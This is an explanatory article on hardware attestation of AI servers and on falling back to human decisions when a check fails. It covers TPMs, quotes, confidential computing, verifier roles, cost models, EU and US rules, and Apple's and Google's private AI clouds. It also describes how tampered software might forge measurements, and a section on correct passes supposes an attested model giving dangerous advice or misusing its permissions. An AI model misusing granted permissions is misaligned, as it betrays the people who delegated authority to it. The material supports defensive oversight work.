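# Hardware attestation of AI systems, and human oversight as the default when it fails

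## How hardware attestation works and how a check can end

Hardware attestation lets one computer give another signed evidence of the software it has loaded. As the computer starts, protected hardware records a fingerprint of each program that loads. On request, the hardware signs these fingerprints with a key that ordinary software cannot read. Someone elsewhere can then compare them with a list of expected values, without having to trust the computer's owner. The technique was developed for personal computers and network equipment. Applied to AI, it would let a hospital check a remote AI service before sending it patient records, or let an auditor check that a company runs the model version it claims to run.

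Any such check can fail, so someone has to decide beforehand what the system will do next. It might refuse the request, continue with fewer rights, or stop and refer the decision to a person. The last option is a human fallback, a rule that passes the decision to an authorised person after a check visibly fails. The idea has no founding text. Designers have assembled it from security engineering, AI governance and runtime assurance, which is the practice of monitoring a running system and switching it to a safer mode when it departs from expected behaviour.

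### Why software cannot vouch for itself

Suppose a company tells its regulator that it serves customers with one particular, audited version of a language model. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, considers this case and finds that the server's own log is insufficient evidence, even if the server records every action, signs the records and chains them together so that later edits show. Every field in the log comes from the same software whose integrity is in doubt, so an operator who swapped the model or switched off a safety filter would still produce well-formed, properly signed records. The signature proves only that some program held the key, not which program.

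Asking the server more questions does not help. Suppose the regulator asks for a hash of the running program. A hash is a short number computed from a file of any length. Practically any change to the file changes the number, and nobody can feasibly build a second file with the same one. But a tampered server can keep a clean copy of the original program on disk and hash that instead. The tampered program can also sign the answer, because it can use the signing key in memory as easily as the original could. Thomas, Schmalz and colleagues (2026) write in *Designing Trustworthy Layered Attestations* that reliable attestation without hardware support "seems hopeless", since a corrupted operating system that controlled the processor would send a remote party the same reply as an uncorrupted one. Network engineers call this the "Lying Endpoint" problem. Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay, in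 *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules*, describe it as malicious software that subverts a device and also keeps the device from reporting its condition.

The solution is to put a few functions where the suspect software cannot reach them. A component that does this is called a root of trust, and every later check assumes that it works correctly. An ordinary server needs three such functions: code that runs first at power-on and takes the first fingerprint, storage that accepts new fingerprints without letting software overwrite old ones, and a signing key for reporting what that storage holds. Nothing beneath them can detect whether they are working correctly. Fedorkow and colleagues point out that no fingerprint can verify the code that takes the first one, and that if the first is wrong, every later one is in question.

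So an assumption remains, but it is smaller and concerns a different party. Sokolov compares the hardware to an aircraft's flight recorder, which a manufacturer seals and an independent investigator opens, while the software log is like a logbook that the crew keep themselves. The regulator in the example no longer has to trust the company, but it still has to trust the chip's maker and whoever reads the evidence.

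### Measured boot

The longest-established hardware for the job is the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small unit that began as a separate chip on the motherboard and now often sits inside the processor. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry body, publishes its specification. A TPM keeps cryptographic keys and signs with them only under set conditions. It also holds a bank of registers, typically 24. The registers that record the boot return to a fixed starting value, usually all zeros, when the machine powers up, and from then on software can change them in one way only:

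new = H(old || measurement)

Here H is a hash function such as SHA-256, the double bar means joining two values end to end, and a measurement is a hash of some code, configuration or data that the machine is about to load. Engineers call this operation "extending" the register. *TCG Trusted Boot Chain in EDK II*, documentation from the open-source firmware project TianoCore, writes the measurement as HASH(Data). The machine therefore hashes twice, first the data alone and then the result together with the register's old value.

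In measured boot, a device extends a register at every step of start-up. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, a 2023 document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that standardises internet protocols, gives the example of a device with start-up code in read-only memory, a bootloader and an operating system kernel. The read-only code measures the bootloader and then starts it. The bootloader does the same for the kernel, and the kernel can do the same for an application. Each stage has to measure the next before handing over control, because afterwards the new program could interfere with the measurement. A tampered kernel will still boot, but the register will hold a trace of it.

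In a toy example, each program is a six-digit number, and the hash squares its input, divides by 997 and keeps the remainder as three digits. The read-only code measures a bootloader, the bootloader measures a kernel, and the kernel measures an AI server program. In the last two columns, someone has changed the kernel's final digit from 6 to 7.

| Stage | Program | Measurement | Register | Measurement, altered kernel | Register, altered kernel |
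|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 000 | – | 000 |
| Bootloader | 204518 | 740 | 247 | 740 | 247 |
| Kernel | 731206 (altered: 731207) | 517 | 325 | 331 | 640 |
| AI server | 118942 | 668 | 570 | 668 | 895 |

In the honest kernel's row, joining the old register value, 247, to the measurement, 517, gives 247517, and the toy hash of that number is 325. With the altered kernel, the measurement is 331, the joined number is 247331 and the register becomes 640. The AI server is identical in both runs, so its measurement is 668 each time, but the final values differ, 570 against 895, because the register's value depends on every earlier measurement. Changing one byte in a real kernel also changes the final value.

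The altered kernel is now running the machine, and whoever altered it wants the register to read 570. The kernel can only extend the register, not write 570 to it directly, so it needs a false measurement that changes 640 to 570. In the toy example, 720 works because 640720 hashes to 570, so the kernel would report 720 for the AI server instead of 668. Trying all thousand candidates would find it quickly. SHA-256 has about 10 to the power of 77 possible outputs, and nobody knows a practical way to run the same search on it.

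It is hard to tell what went wrong from a single final value, so the firmware also keeps an event log that lists every measurement in order. Anyone can replay the log through the update rule and check whether the result matches the register's value. The log needs no protection, since an edited log no longer replays correctly. Firmware also spreads the measurements over several registers. TianoCore's rule of thumb is that even-numbered registers are for code and odd-numbered ones are for configuration. Firmware leaves out clock readings, fan speeds and serial numbers so that the values stay the same across boots and across identical machines.

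Boot measurements usually cover the firmware, loader and kernel. They include a language model's weights only if someone arranges to measure them too, and Sokolov notes that not every deployment today does this. Without that step, even a flawless attestation identifies the server but not the model.

### The quote, the nonce and the certificate chain

A remote verifier needs the register values in a form that the machine's software cannot fake, so the TPM has a command that produces a signed record called a quote. According to a tutorial on the command, *TPM2_Quote()*, the chip hashes the registers that the caller selects and signs that hash, along with some metadata and any extra data the caller supplies. The register values are sent separately and unsigned, with the event log, and the recipient checks that they match the signed hash.

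The extra data in a quote lets the checking party confirm that the quote is fresh. Otherwise, an operator could save a quote from a day when the machine was clean and replay it after tampering. The checking party first sends a nonce, an unpredictable number that it uses only once, and the chip includes the nonce in the signed quote. A saved quote would contain the wrong number. Birkholz and colleagues note that a matching nonce shows only that the chip signed after the challenge went out. The measurements may date from a boot months earlier, and the machine's state may change the moment after signing. They also describe two alternatives to nonces. Signed timestamps need a trustworthy clock, which many protected environments lack. With epoch identifiers, a distributor periodically sends the same marker to everyone involved, and evidence that carries an old marker is out of date.

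The checking party also needs to know whose key signed the quote, since a forger could generate a key and sign anything with it. The manufacturer therefore places a key, or a secret seed for one, in each genuine chip and issues a certificate for that key. This certificate supports a second one for the attestation key that signs quotes. The checking party stores the manufacturer's public key and uses it to verify the chain of certificates down to the attestation key. TPMs also guard against misuse of a genuine key. Every quote begins with a fixed marker, and the chip will not use an attestation key to sign outside data that starts with the same marker, so software cannot write a false quote and have the chip sign it.

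With all the pieces in hand, the check runs roughly as follows:

1. Follow the certificates from the manufacturer's key down to the attestation key.
2. Verify the signature on the quote.
3. Compare the nonce in the quote with the one sent.
4. Replay the event log and confirm that it reproduces the signed register values.
5. Compare each measurement in the log with its reference value, the figure that an approved version of that program should give. The software's maker usually supplies it.

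In the toy example, the altered kernel passes the first four steps because the chip is genuine, the signature is valid, the nonce is fresh, and the log of 740, 331 and 668 replays to 895. It fails the fifth step because the second log entry is 331 and the reference value is 517.

A match at step five means that the program is the expected one. How useful that is depends on what people know about the program. Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) says that a software hash becomes meaningful only when it is connected to something real, such as an audit. Operators can also publish their programs and list them in a transparency log, a public record that nobody can change without detection. This does not guarantee that anyone reads the code, but it stops an operator from deploying a malicious build and hiding it afterwards.

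A second weakness is that evidence recorded only at boot misses attacks on the running system, as Thomas and colleagues observe, and servers may run for months between restarts. Tools that re-examine a running kernel exist but are much less common than measured boot. Fedorkow and colleagues exclude continuous checking of a running system's memory from their scope because they consider it a much larger problem.

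### Trusted execution environments and confidential virtual machines

A TPM reports on a machine but does not hide its contents, so an administrator can still read whatever passes through memory. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area that keeps code and data out of reach of the machine's operator. According to RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, an encryption engine encrypts data before it goes to memory and decrypts it only for computation, so the contents stay protected even if the operating system is compromised. The processor can also measure what the protected area contains and attest to it. In Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), an early example, the protected area, called an enclave, sits inside a single ordinary program. Thomas and colleagues note that an SGX enclave cannot make system calls, the requests programs use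 to get services from the operating system, and so cannot serve as a basis for attesting to the rest of the machine.

Confidential virtual machines extend protection to a whole virtual machine, with its own operating system and applications. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP both work this way. The hypervisor, the software a cloud company uses to run many virtual machines on one computer, can start the machine but cannot read its memory. The processor signs a record that ties the hash of the starting image to a public key, and the matching private key stays inside the virtual machine. A remote party who receives a message signed with that key therefore knows which starting image it came from. But Thomas and colleagues stress that a Linux system in such a machine is just as open to malicious input as one running anywhere else. Large AI models run mostly on accelerators rather than the main processor,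 so the protection also has to extend to graphics chips that produce their own attestations.

### Attester, verifier and relying party

Checking evidence and acting on it are separate jobs in attestation. Birkholz and colleagues define three main roles. The attester is the machine that produces the evidence. The verifier checks the evidence against reference values and a policy, and issues a signed verdict called the "attestation result". The relying party is the person or system that reads the verdict and decides what to do. In the hospital example, the AI server is the attester and the hospital's records system is the relying party. The verifier could be a service run by the chip maker, an independent firm or the hospital itself, since one organisation may hold several roles.

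The verdict can reach the relying party in two ways. In the "passport" model, the attester obtains a verdict from the verifier and shows it to any relying party that asks. In the "background-check" model, the attester gives its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to the verifier. A passport verdict is quicker to reuse, but it may be older as a result. A background check takes longer and reveals the evidence to the relying party.

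On either route, the relying party applies its own policy, so it can still refuse an attester after a favourable verdict. For example, a verifier might confirm that a laptop is genuine and healthy, but a company might admit only laptops that it owns. Under the architecture, a relying party treats the attester as non-compliant until it receives an authentic verdict that satisfies its policy.

### Match, mismatch, stale, missing or inconclusive

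Sokolov produced several of the possible endings in a small experiment, using a software-emulated TPM on one workstation with a stand-in measurement for an AI model in one of the registers. With a clean state and a fresh nonce, the quote matched the reference values. When Sokolov put a different model measurement into the register, the signature still verified, but the result was a mismatch because the values no longer agreed. When Sokolov replayed the first quote against a new nonce, the freshness check failed and the evidence counted as stale. The experiment shows that a verifier can tell these cases apart, though an emulator cannot show that any hardware is secure. The distinction matters because the cases suggest different causes. Stale evidence may mean a replay attack or a slow network, while a mismatch means that something on the machine differs from the approved version.

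Evidence or a verdict may also be missing. A machine may have no attestation hardware, or a fault may cut the connection. Birkholz and colleagues list three ways the process can fail: the verifier is unreachable, the evidence does not satisfy the verifier's policy, or the verdict does not satisfy the relying party's policy. Finally, a check can be inconclusive, meaning that the verifier examines the evidence but reaches no judgement.

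A second IETF document, *Attestation Results for Secure Interactions* (AR4SI; Voit, Birkholz and colleagues, 2026), gives relying parties a common scale for these verdicts, whatever brand of chip the evidence came from. It is still a working draft, dated May 2026, and expires on 19 November 2026. The verifier scores up to eight aspects of a machine separately, including its hardware, its configuration and the programs in its memory. Each score is a whole number from −128 to 127 and falls into one of four tiers.

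| Tier | Values | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Affirming | 2 to 31, −2 to −32 | The verifier supports this aspect of the machine's trustworthiness |
| Warning | 32 to 95, −33 to −96 | The verifier has found a reason for caution |
| Contraindicated | 96 to 127, −97 to −128 | The verifier considers the machine explicitly untrustworthy in this respect |
| None | 0, 1, −1 | The verifier makes no assertion |

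The draft standardises the reasons for scores above 1 and leaves others to define the reasons for scores below −1. If several scores could apply, the verifier must choose the most damaging tier. Because of its altered kernel, the toy machine would probably score 33 for its programs, which means unrecognised software in memory, or 96 if the verifier already knew that the kernel was malicious. Evidence that fails cryptographic checks scores 99.

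The None tier covers inconclusive cases and has three values. A 0 means that the evidence was insufficient, a 1 that it contained elements the verifier could not evaluate, and a −1 that the verifier malfunctioned. Under the draft, relying parties treat a 0 exactly as if nobody had made any claim. Stale evidence has no tier of its own. Sokolov, who maps the experiment's outcomes onto the draft, treats staleness as a separate condition that depends on nonces and expiry dates.

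Whether a machine passes or fails is partly a matter of policy, as the Warning tier shows. Genuine hardware with a known, unrepaired vulnerability scores 32, and the draft lets each relying party decide how to respond. One may accept the machine for an hour while a repair goes through, and another may reject it at once.

### Detected failures, forged passes and correct passes

A detected failure is a check that visibly does not pass because the evidence is mismatched, stale or missing. An inconclusive verdict has the same practical effect if the relying party requires a clear pass. A sound machine can also fail a check, for example when a legitimate software update causes a mismatch because nobody has added the new version to the reference values. The Trusted Computing Group worries about the cost of such errors in AI data centres, where a large cluster needs nearly all its parts working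 and one bad attestation signal can lead operators to scrap sound hardware worth millions. It wants nearly every failure to reflect a genuine problem before operators scrap machines because of one.

A forged pass is a check that succeeds although the system does not match the evidence, and the relying party cannot tell it from a real pass. Thomas and colleagues treat attestation as a game that the adversary wins if a corrupted system passes the appraisal. A verifier that rejected every machine would never lose this game but would be useless, so the design must also accept uncorrupted machines. It can do so safely only against adversaries whose abilities are specified. For example, an attacker who extracts an attestation key from a chip can sign whatever measurements the verifier expects, and researchers have broken attestation in this way and others.

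In the remaining case, the check works correctly but the model behaves badly. The hardware is genuine, the nonce is fresh, and the hash of the model's weights is the expected one, yet the model gives dangerous advice or uses its permissions for something its owner never wanted. Attestation establishes which model is running and on what hardware. Predicting how the model will act requires testing and monitoring, and Sokolov adds that even a perfect appraisal "says nothing about whether an action was authorised". A bank that attests its AI agent and receives a clean verdict knows that this is the agent it installed, but not whether the payment the agent just requested is sensible.

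A rule of the form "if the check fails, do this" therefore applies only when a failure is detected. A forged pass will not trigger it, nor will a correct pass for a model that behaves badly.

### What a relying party can do

A verdict has no effect until somebody makes a privilege depend on it. The Trusted Computing Group remarks that a verifier has no effect on security if it only writes its results to a log that nobody reads. The natural response to a good verdict is for the relying party to release the data, decryption key or control it was guarding.

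After a bad verdict, the relying party can refuse to proceed. Birkholz and colleagues give the examples of a bank system that transacts only with machines known to be in a good state and a healthcare system that sends records only to such machines. A relying party that refuses unless every required check has passed "fails closed", so stale or missing evidence stops an action just as a mismatch does. In another of their use cases, a protected timer forces a device to reboot if fresh, healthy verdicts stop arriving, so that malicious software cannot keep control of it.

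A milder response is to keep the machine connected but reduce its privileges, either by blocking its access to sensitive systems or by limiting how much it may send. Voit and colleagues mention such rate limits, as well as confining a connection to one isolated part of the relying party's system. A comparable step for an AI agent would be to let it keep reading documents but block it from sending payments.

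The relying party can also hold the action, show an authorised person the verdict and the pending request, and wait for an answer. This takes more preparation than the automatic responses because someone must first name the person, give them enough information to judge the request, and decide what happens if they don't reply. Neither IETF document lists this option. Birkholz and colleagues come closest when they suggest flagging a failed machine for repair, but that brings in a technician to fix the machine rather than to decide on its request.

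## Why a failed check is meant to hand decisions to people

Refusing to deal with a machine that fails attestation needs little defence. Handing its decision to a person needs more, because people are slower than software, cost money and make mistakes. The argument for doing so is mainly about authority, and it has five steps:

1. A person or organisation gave a system authority to act on its behalf.
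2. The authority went to a known system: a particular model, with particular software, on particular hardware.
3. After a failed check, nobody knows whether that system is still the one running.
4. The authority therefore lapses until someone renews it.
5. In the meantime, the decision goes back to whoever granted the authority.

Suppose a bank has tested an AI agent and allowed it to pay suppliers. While a payment is waiting, the hash of the agent's model does not match the reference value. The bank's permission covered only the version it tested, so someone at the bank has to decide whether to make the payment.

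The agent's permission lapses whether the check fails because of tampering or a legitimate update, so the bank does not have to diagnose the fault before it acts. The drawback is that harmless faults also interrupt the agent's work.

### Who proposed which part

The default to human oversight has no founding text. Its parts come from separate writings on computer security, AI agents and weapons, and most of the writers don't make the whole argument.

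The oldest part of this default is the idea that authority lapses when a check fails. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out eight design principles for protection mechanisms. One of them, which they credit to E. Glaser in 1965, is fail-safe defaults: "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." Nobody has access unless a rule grants it. They argue that a mistake in a rule that grants access tends to lock out someone who should get in, and that person soon complains, while a mistake in a list of exclusions tends to let in someone who should stay out, which can go unnoticed. By the same reasoning, an agent without a valid attestation verdict should start with no permissions.

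Another of their principles, complete mediation, is that a system should check every access for authority. Saltzer and Schroeder are sceptical of designs that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since. Under this principle, the bank should not rely on a check the system passed yesterday to approve a payment today.

The default under both principles is refusal, and neither brings in a person. The paper comes closest to a human fallback with the example of an airline that might deny its reservation agents the power to print passenger lists, so that a police request for one has to go to the right level of management. The computer's refusal sends the decision to someone with more authority, but the airline sets this limit in advance for a sensitive kind of request, not because a check on a machine has failed.

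*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, claims that legitimate authority starts with the human user. It ranks the participants in an agent's action in five layers: the human user, the organisation that deploys the agent, the main agent, any sub-agents it starts, and the tools they call. Every action should trace back to something the user delegated and stay within it, and the user should be able to contest the action afterwards. In a well-built system, authority can only shrink as it passes down the layers.

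There is some doubt about who should get the decision back, because the deploying organisation grants authority as well as the user. It supplies the agent's credentials and can forbid things that the user asks for. The choice matters for attestation. If a hospital's remote AI service fails a check and the alert goes to an engineer at the AI company, the hospital must again trust the company it wanted to check. The decision about the patient records should go to someone at the hospital.

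*CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026), a framework for evaluating AI agents in businesses, comes closer to the full default. Sure uses "standing" to mean the authority that a user, agent or approval chain holds at a particular time, and wants a system to prove standing before an action takes effect. For example, a finance agent may prepare a $75,000 payment but must not send the instruction until it has the approval required for that amount. If authority or evidence is missing, the options include refusing, narrowing, quarantining or escalating the action. Escalation has no special priority among these options, and the framework concerns business controls rather than signed evidence from hardware.

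*A Framework for Execution-Time AI Governance*, a personal proposal on the European Commission's Futurium discussion site, is closer to attestation. Its main idea is that an AI system may compute an output without authority to put it into effect. A separate layer holds the decryption key, signing key or release token that the output needs, and releases it only after several checks, including one that the operator has not quietly swapped the model. The proposal calls for "fail-closed controls and escalation pathways at machine speed" but does not specify who would receive an escalated case or how they would judge it.

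These sources support the claim that an agent's authority lapses when a check fails better than they support the claim that decisions should then pass to a person. The grantor has the right to decide, but can use that right in advance by adopting a rule. If the bank's directors order that every payment from an unverified agent be rejected, they have already made the decision and don't need to be consulted about each payment. The argument from authority therefore establishes who may decide, but whether that person should review each case depends on whether case-by-case review gives better results than a fixed rule.

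### Refusing, narrowing or asking

The simplest fixed rule is to refuse the action when the check fails. This works at any hour and at machine speed, and needs no human judgement. It suits actions that can wait, such as sending a batch of records for analysis.

But stopping can do harm too. Saltzer and Schroeder describe an owner who withdraws access to a file while someone is using it. Letting the person finish may be unacceptable if the file turns out to be sensitive, but cutting them off at once may severely disrupt their work. Saltzer and Schroeder also count "unauthorized denial of use" as one of three basic kinds of security violation, alongside unauthorised release and modification of information. If the relying party refuses whenever a check fails, an attacker who cannot forge a pass may still be able to stop the system by causing a failure, perhaps just by cutting the connection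 to the verifier.

Some machines also have no safe way to stop. According to *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, most of today's military drones, ground robots and uncrewed boats depend on a continuous link to a human operator, and most drop from the sky or drift off course when jamming or terrain cuts that link. A human fallback would not help them either, because the operator cannot reach them without the link.

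A middle course is to reduce the system's privileges. This follows another of the 1975 principles, least privilege, which says that every program should have only the permissions its job requires. Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, proposes a version for weapons in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point. He argues that a weapon that loses its data link or satellite navigation should immediately lose the permissions that depended on them. It might no longer be allowed to fire but could still navigate, keep track of a target, relay data or fly back to a set area.

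Oktenli's main concern is how permissions are restored. If the software restores full permission as soon as the link returns, even for a few seconds, an enemy could switch the weapon's permissions on and off with short bursts of jamming, which require fewer resources and are harder to locate than continuous jamming. Oktenli therefore wants permissions to shrink immediately but return slowly, after evidence that stays good for some time, independent confirmation, fresh input from an operator, or some mix of these. Thermostats similarly switch on and off at slightly different temperatures to avoid switching repeatedly. An AI server raises a similar problem if it fails attestation and then passes five minutes later for unknown reasons.

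Oktenli considers the objection that an enemy who knows jamming narrows a weapon's permissions will jam all the time to stay safe. Oktenli replies that the enemy is jamming already, and that leaving a weapon with full permission on bad evidence "simply converts uncertainty into permission." Oktenli proposes planning in advance which useful functions survive a failure. This is reasonable for functions such as navigation, but it means the enemy can sometimes stop the weapon from firing. The essay is a design argument and presents no trials.

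Asking a person has a clear advantage over both automatic responses because a person can find out things the machine cannot. The bank's reviewer can phone the software vendor, learn that an update went out overnight and let the payment through. But the system still has to do something while the reviewer is on the phone, so in practice a human fallback includes a temporary refusal or a temporary cut in privileges. For example, a system can cut privileges at once, then ask a person whether to restore them.

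### How many alarms would be real

Whether a person can do this job well depends partly on how often the alarm is false. The author's two calculations below illustrate this with invented figures.

Suppose that a company runs 100,000 attestation checks a day. One check in a million meets a compromised machine, and the check always detects it. Sound machines fail 0.1% of the time because of missed updates, network faults and the like. On an average day, the company then sees:

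- 100,000 × 0.000001 = 0.1 real alarms, or one every ten days
- 100,000 × 0.001 = about 100 false alarms

About one alarm in 1,000 is real, even though the check catches every compromise and clears 99.9% of sound machines. Most alarms are false because compromises are much rarer than faults. If each alarm took five minutes to review, reviewing them all would take more than eight hours a day, and people tend to pay less attention to an alarm that is nearly always false.

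Better maintenance would help more than a better reviewer. If the company reduced false failures to 0.01%, it would see about ten alarms a day, and one in 100 would be real. Half of the alarms would be real only if false failures were as rare as compromises, at one per million checks, which is a thousand times rarer than in the example.

### When review is worth its cost

A low share of real alarms does not by itself make review pointless, because a single compromise may be very expensive. The second illustration compares the average cost of three responses to a failed check: proceeding anyway, stopping, and asking a reviewer. It uses six quantities:

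- *p* is the chance that the system is compromised, given that the check has failed.
- *L* is the harm if a compromised system goes ahead.
- *S* is the cost of stopping.
- *R* is the cost of one review.
- *q* is the reviewer's catch rate, the share of compromised systems that the reviewer stops.
- *f* is the false-stop rate, the share of sound systems that the reviewer stops by mistake.

Proceeding costs *pL* on average, and stopping costs *S*. Review costs

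R + p(1 − q)L + [pq + (1 − p)f]S

The first term is the cost of the review. The second is the harm from compromised systems that the reviewer lets through. In the third, the square brackets contain the probability that the reviewer stops the system, rightly or wrongly, and *S* is the loss from each stop.

In this example, *p* = 0.001, matching the one real alarm in 1,000 above. The harm is $10,000,000, and a review costs $50. The reviewer catches 80% of compromised systems and wrongly stops 5% of sound ones.

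| Response | Average cost if stopping costs $2,000 | Average cost if stopping costs $20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Stop | $2,000 | $20,000 |
| Review | $2,151.50 | $3,065 |

Refusal is slightly cheaper than the other options when stopping a system costs $2,000, but review is cheapest by a wide margin when stopping costs $20,000. In that second case, review costs $3,065 in total: $50 for the review itself, $2,000 for missed compromises and $1,015 for stopping systems, nearly all of them sound.

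With the other figures unchanged, review is the cheapest response if stopping costs between about $2,160 and $156,650. Below that range, it is cheaper to refuse automatically. Above it, the cheapest response is to ignore the failed check, because only one alarm in 1,000 is real and even a 5% rate of mistaken stops costs more than the attacks. An organisation in that position should make its checks more reliable or find a cheaper way to stop.

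Reducing privileges is one such way. Suppose blocking the agent's payments while letting it continue other work costs $1,000 and leaves only $500,000 at risk. The average cost is then $1,000 plus 0.001 × $500,000, or $1,500, which is less than any figure in the table.

The result also depends on how many compromised systems the reviewer catches. In the $20,000 case, a reviewer who catches fewer than about 10.5% of them is worse than no check, because the mistaken stops cost more than the rare catches save. In the $2,000 case, raising the catch rate from 80% to 82% would make review cheaper than refusal. Few organisations will know their reviewers' catch rate to within two percentage points, so when stops are cheap, refusal is the sensible choice because it is simpler.

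The formula leaves out the losses from delay while the reviewer decides, unless *R* includes them, and it treats *p* as fixed. An attacker could flood the reviewer with false failures. That would lower the chance that any one alarm is real, so the expected loss from proceeding would look smaller, and it would probably also make the reviewer less careful.

### What the law requires

Lawmakers and defence officials already require human control over some automated systems. Their rules resemble the human fallback, but a failed attestation doesn't trigger any of them.

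Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The Act's high-risk category includes systems that sort job applicants, score people's credit or form a safety component of a medical device. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, disregard or reverse its output, and bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. The article also calls for overseers to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

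All this gives a person the power to step in, but it does not require the system to hand over a decision when a check fails. Article 14 comes closest to requiring a human decision in its rule on remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd. With some exceptions, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. But this rule applies whether or not anything has gone wrong.

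Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. High-risk systems must withstand errors and faults, and providers may achieve this with backup or fail-safe plans. Providers must also guard against attempts to alter a system's behaviour, for instance by poisoning its training data. A provider could reasonably use attestation to detect a swapped model, and hand decisions to people as its fail-safe plan. But neither article mentions attestation, and a provider could comply with both in other ways.

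The Act, as adopted in 2024, would have applied these articles from 2 August 2026 to systems in listed uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law. In May 2026 the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, agreed to postpone the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028.

The United States has a more specific rule for weapons. Directive 3000.09, the Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, binds only that department. Human Rights Watch (2023) points out that it leaves out the Central Intelligence Agency, which has also used armed drones. The original version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), contained a rule for lost communications. It applied to semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms. Such weapons attack only targets that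 a human operator has selected, and if the link to the operator weakened or failed, they were not to select and attack new targets by themselves. The rule limited the weapon to the last decision a person had made when no person could be reached.

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which replaced the earlier version, omits the lost-communications rule, but its definitions preserve part of the rule's effect. A weapon designed to choose its own targets once the link drops would count as autonomous in that mode, so it would generally need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. The old rule prohibited that design outright for this class of weapon.

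The 2023 version keeps a broader rule from 2012 that is closer to a human fallback. Weapons must complete an attack within the time, area and other limits that their commanders intend. A weapon that cannot do so must end the attack or "obtain additional operator input before continuing". The department allows either refusal or a human decision and leaves the choice to the designers. It also recognises that stopping has drawbacks, adding in its definition of failure that reducing risk does not mean "never engaging targets". A failed attestation would trigger this rule only if commanders had made a valid attestation a limit on the attack. The directive requires protection against tampering and cyberattack but does not mention attestation.

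This text may soon be replaced. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed January 2023 as the latest update. On 5 June, according to CSIS, a presidential memorandum ordered the secretary of defense to issue a new version within 90 days and review it every year. In late July, Just Security, a law and policy journal, described the update as pending. The deadline fell on 3 September 2026, and it is unclear whether the department met it.

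## Private AI services that refuse unverified servers

Apple, Google, Meta and a smaller firm, Tinfoil, already run AI models on remote servers that are supposed to answer customers' requests without letting the companies' own staff read them. All four use attestation to check these servers, and have chosen to withhold data automatically from any server that fails rather than have a person review the failure.

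### One request to Private Cloud Compute

Apple's devices run small AI models and send harder requests to larger models in a data centre. End-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and the recipient read a message, would not work here because the model has to read the request to answer it. *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple's overview of the service it introduced in 2024, describes a server designed to use the data only to answer the request, delete it afterwards and hide it from everyone else, including Apple's administrators.

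Suppose someone asks an iPhone for help with a long document, and the phone needs the larger model. The request goes through roughly these steps:

1. The phone puts together the prompt, the choice of model and some settings. It adds a single-use credential that shows the request is legitimate without identifying the user.
2. It asks a load balancer, a machine that spreads work across servers, where to send the request. Another company relays the traffic, so Apple does not see the phone's internet address. The load balancer replies with a small set of servers, which Apple calls nodes, that are probably free.
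3. The phone checks each node's certificate, which Apple issues only after inspecting the hardware.
4. It compares each node's signed measurements with a public log of the software releases that Apple has approved.
5. It encrypts the request with a payload key, then encrypts that key to the public key of each node that passed.
6. One of those nodes decrypts the request, runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the data.

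The check is effective because the phone encrypts the payload key only to nodes that pass it. If the load balancer offers five nodes and one runs software that is missing from the log, the phone encrypts the key to the other four, and the fifth could not read the request even if it received a copy. If all five fail, the phone sends nothing. Apple's overview describes no way for the user or Apple's staff to approve an unverified node.

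As with any transparency log, a match does not show that the software is trustworthy. Apple promises to publish the software behind each entry within 90 days, or when the relevant update comes out if that is sooner, so that researchers can check it for hidden logging or other faults. A malicious release could therefore handle requests for weeks before outsiders could examine it, but Apple could not later deny having run it.

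Apple also guards against changes after boot. A node runs only programs on a list that Apple has signed, and its security processor prevents any change to the list while the node is running. The same processor holds decryption keys that cannot be copied out of it. It also generates new random keys for the node's disk at every restart, which makes any data left from before the restart unreadable.

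An attacker with physical access to a node might still compromise it, but Apple's design makes it hard to target a particular person this way. The load balancer has no information about who sent a request, so it cannot route a particular person's requests to a compromised node, and only a few nodes can read each request. One compromised node would expose a small share of requests, from people the attacker could not choose.

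In June 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, a project that Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) of Google Cloud also announced. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says Apple devices will still trust only software that Apple has approved. The hardware now includes Intel processors, NVIDIA graphics chips and Google's Titan security chip. Apple records every machine in the fleet in a ledger that it can add to but cannot edit undetected. Where a compromised component could leak user data, the software's attestation must rest on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. Apple said it would phase in the service's full protections over the summer.

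### Who does the checking at Google, Meta and Tinfoil

A phone that uses Google's service relies more on the operator. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025), a review by the security firm NCC Group for Google, describes the chain of trust. The phone's software contains a fixed public key, and an internal Google service called Keystore holds the matching private key. When a request arrives, the front-end server needs Keystore to decrypt it. Keystore does so only if the server presents a token from Borg Prime, the system that manages all tasks on Google's network, and Borg Prime issues the token only after verifying the server's attestation.

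In the IETF's terms, Borg Prime is the verifier, Keystore is the relying party, and the token is a passport. The phone can verify only that some server can use the right key. If the server fails its check, it gets no token, so the connection fails.

Anderson and colleagues conclude that this protects users well against a rogue administrator, but not against Google acting as a whole. The company could have Borg Prime issue a false token to an altered server that copies out the data. They consider this power unavoidable, because any practical AI model must work on readable data and the maker of the hardware could always build in a way to extract it. Mathematical methods for computing on encrypted data can handle only simple tasks, and running a modern AI model with them takes millions to billions of times more computation.

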